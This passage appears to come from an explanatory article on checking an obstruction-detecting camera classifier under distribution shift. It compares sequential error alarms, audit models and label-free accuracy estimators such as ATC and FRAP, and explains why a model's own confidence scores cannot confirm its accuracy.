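| 120 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 260 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 410 | 3 | 24.4 |

The third error raises the alarm. At a true error rate of 1%, the test needs about 300 labels on average to raise it. The test would usually miss a rise from 0.001 to 0.002, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the claim still holds.

The operator should restart the test each month. After 1,000 correct labels, the value drops to about 0.02, and it would take at least five more errors to reach 20. Restarting avoids this delay but allows up to a 5% chance of a false alarm each month in each condition. The test also assumes independent labels, so staff should check one image per approach.

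After an alarm, engineers may have only a few labels from the new conditions. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes using those labels to train a separate audit model that predicts whether the existing classifier is right. This can be easier than retraining the classifier. For example, if random errors have become equally common across all inputs, the audit model has to learn only one error rate.

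### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled outputs. The simplest estimate is the average confidence score, which is correct only if the scores are still calibrated on average. Garg and colleagues proposed a better method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). The engineer uses labelled data to find a cut-off $t$ such that the share of outputs scoring below $t$ equals the error rate. The estimated error rate on new data is then the share of new outputs that score below $t$.

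Suppose the camera mislabels 1% of its test images, and 1% of all test images score below 0.7. If 6% of next month's images score below 0.7, ATC estimates an error rate of 6%. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the relation between low scores and errors has to stay the same. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

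Their proof that unlabelled data alone can't determine accuracy means that no method of estimating accuracy without labels works for every shift. Suppose 10% of new images show a dark strip across the road, and the classifier labels them all "clear". In one district the strips are repaired asphalt, so the label is correct. In another they are planks that look identical, so it is wrong. Any such method gives both districts the same estimate, but their true accuracies differ by ten percentage points, so the estimate must be wrong by at least five points in one of them.

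Garg and colleagues show that finding a classifier's accuracy without labels is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data. One direction is easy to see, because an engineer who could measure every classifier's accuracy could pick the best. Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't help, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows the same for prediction sets.

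A method can still work if the engineer knows what kind of shift has occurred. But *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research makes strong assumptions about the source of the shift, even though population changes and data faults can happen together. For example, the camera could enter a new district and develop a loose lens in the same week.

### Why a suspect score cannot check itself

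Suppose 500 of 10,000 new images show fallen scaffolding, and the classifier labels them all "clear" with a score of 0.98. On the other 9,500 images it behaves as before, so 95 are wrong and 95 score below 0.7. The true error rate is 595 in 10,000, or about 6%. ATC counts only the 95 low scores and estimates 0.95%, slightly less than the 1% before the scaffolding appeared, because the new mistakes all have high scores.

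Comparing several models may not solve the problem. One method trains two copies of a network and estimates the error rate as the share of images on which they disagree. If both copies wrongly label the scaffolding "clear", the method misses the error.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, from June 2026, criticises methods that rely only on the suspect model's outputs. Its method, FRAP, adds an outside model such as CLIP. FRAP first adjusts the outside model's temperature so that its predictions on the new images resemble the suspect model's. It then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how closely the suspect model matches this average. Finally, it converts the result into an error rate using a cut-off fitted on labelled data, as in ATC.

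The table shows how far the estimated error rates were from the true ones, in percentage points. Living17 is a collection of animal photographs.

| Method | Average over 18 tests | Living17, natural shift | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 22.1 | 2.0 |
| Disagreement between copies | 14.9 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| ATC | 8.5 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| COTT, the best earlier method | 6.7 | 7.8 | 13.8 |
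| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 5.4 | 12.4 |

FRAP had the lowest average error, but only by 0.2 points, and was best on six of the 18 tests. No method was reliable on every test. The average confidence method, for example, did well on digits but very badly on Living17.

FRAP also remains partly circular, because it adjusts the outside model using the suspect model's confidence, which the researchers acknowledge is often too high under shift. When they used SigLIP as the outside model, this adjustment gave an average error of 7.3 points, compared with 5.7 for SigLIP's own fixed temperature. Even when they replaced the outside model with random probabilities, the average error was only 8.1 points, slightly better than ATC, so much of FRAP's accuracy can't come from outside knowledge.

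*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most of its method's errors were below ten percentage points. The method compares the detector's predictions with the class frequencies in the training data, so its estimates could be wrong when obstructions become more common.

Label-free estimates are too inaccurate to support the camera's claim, because their typical error of 6.5 percentage points is 65 times the claimed limit of 0.1%. The operator can still use them as an alarm. A sudden increase in low scores is a good reason to slow the vehicles and collect labels, but the lack of one is no evidence that the vehicles are safe.

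The radar gives a more independent check. If it normally contradicts 2 in 1,000 accepted "clear" labels and that rises to 10 in 1,000, either the radar is raising more false alarms or the camera is missing more obstructions. Staff can look at those recordings first, without using the camera's score. They still need the random sample because the radar can't reveal obstructions that both sensors miss.
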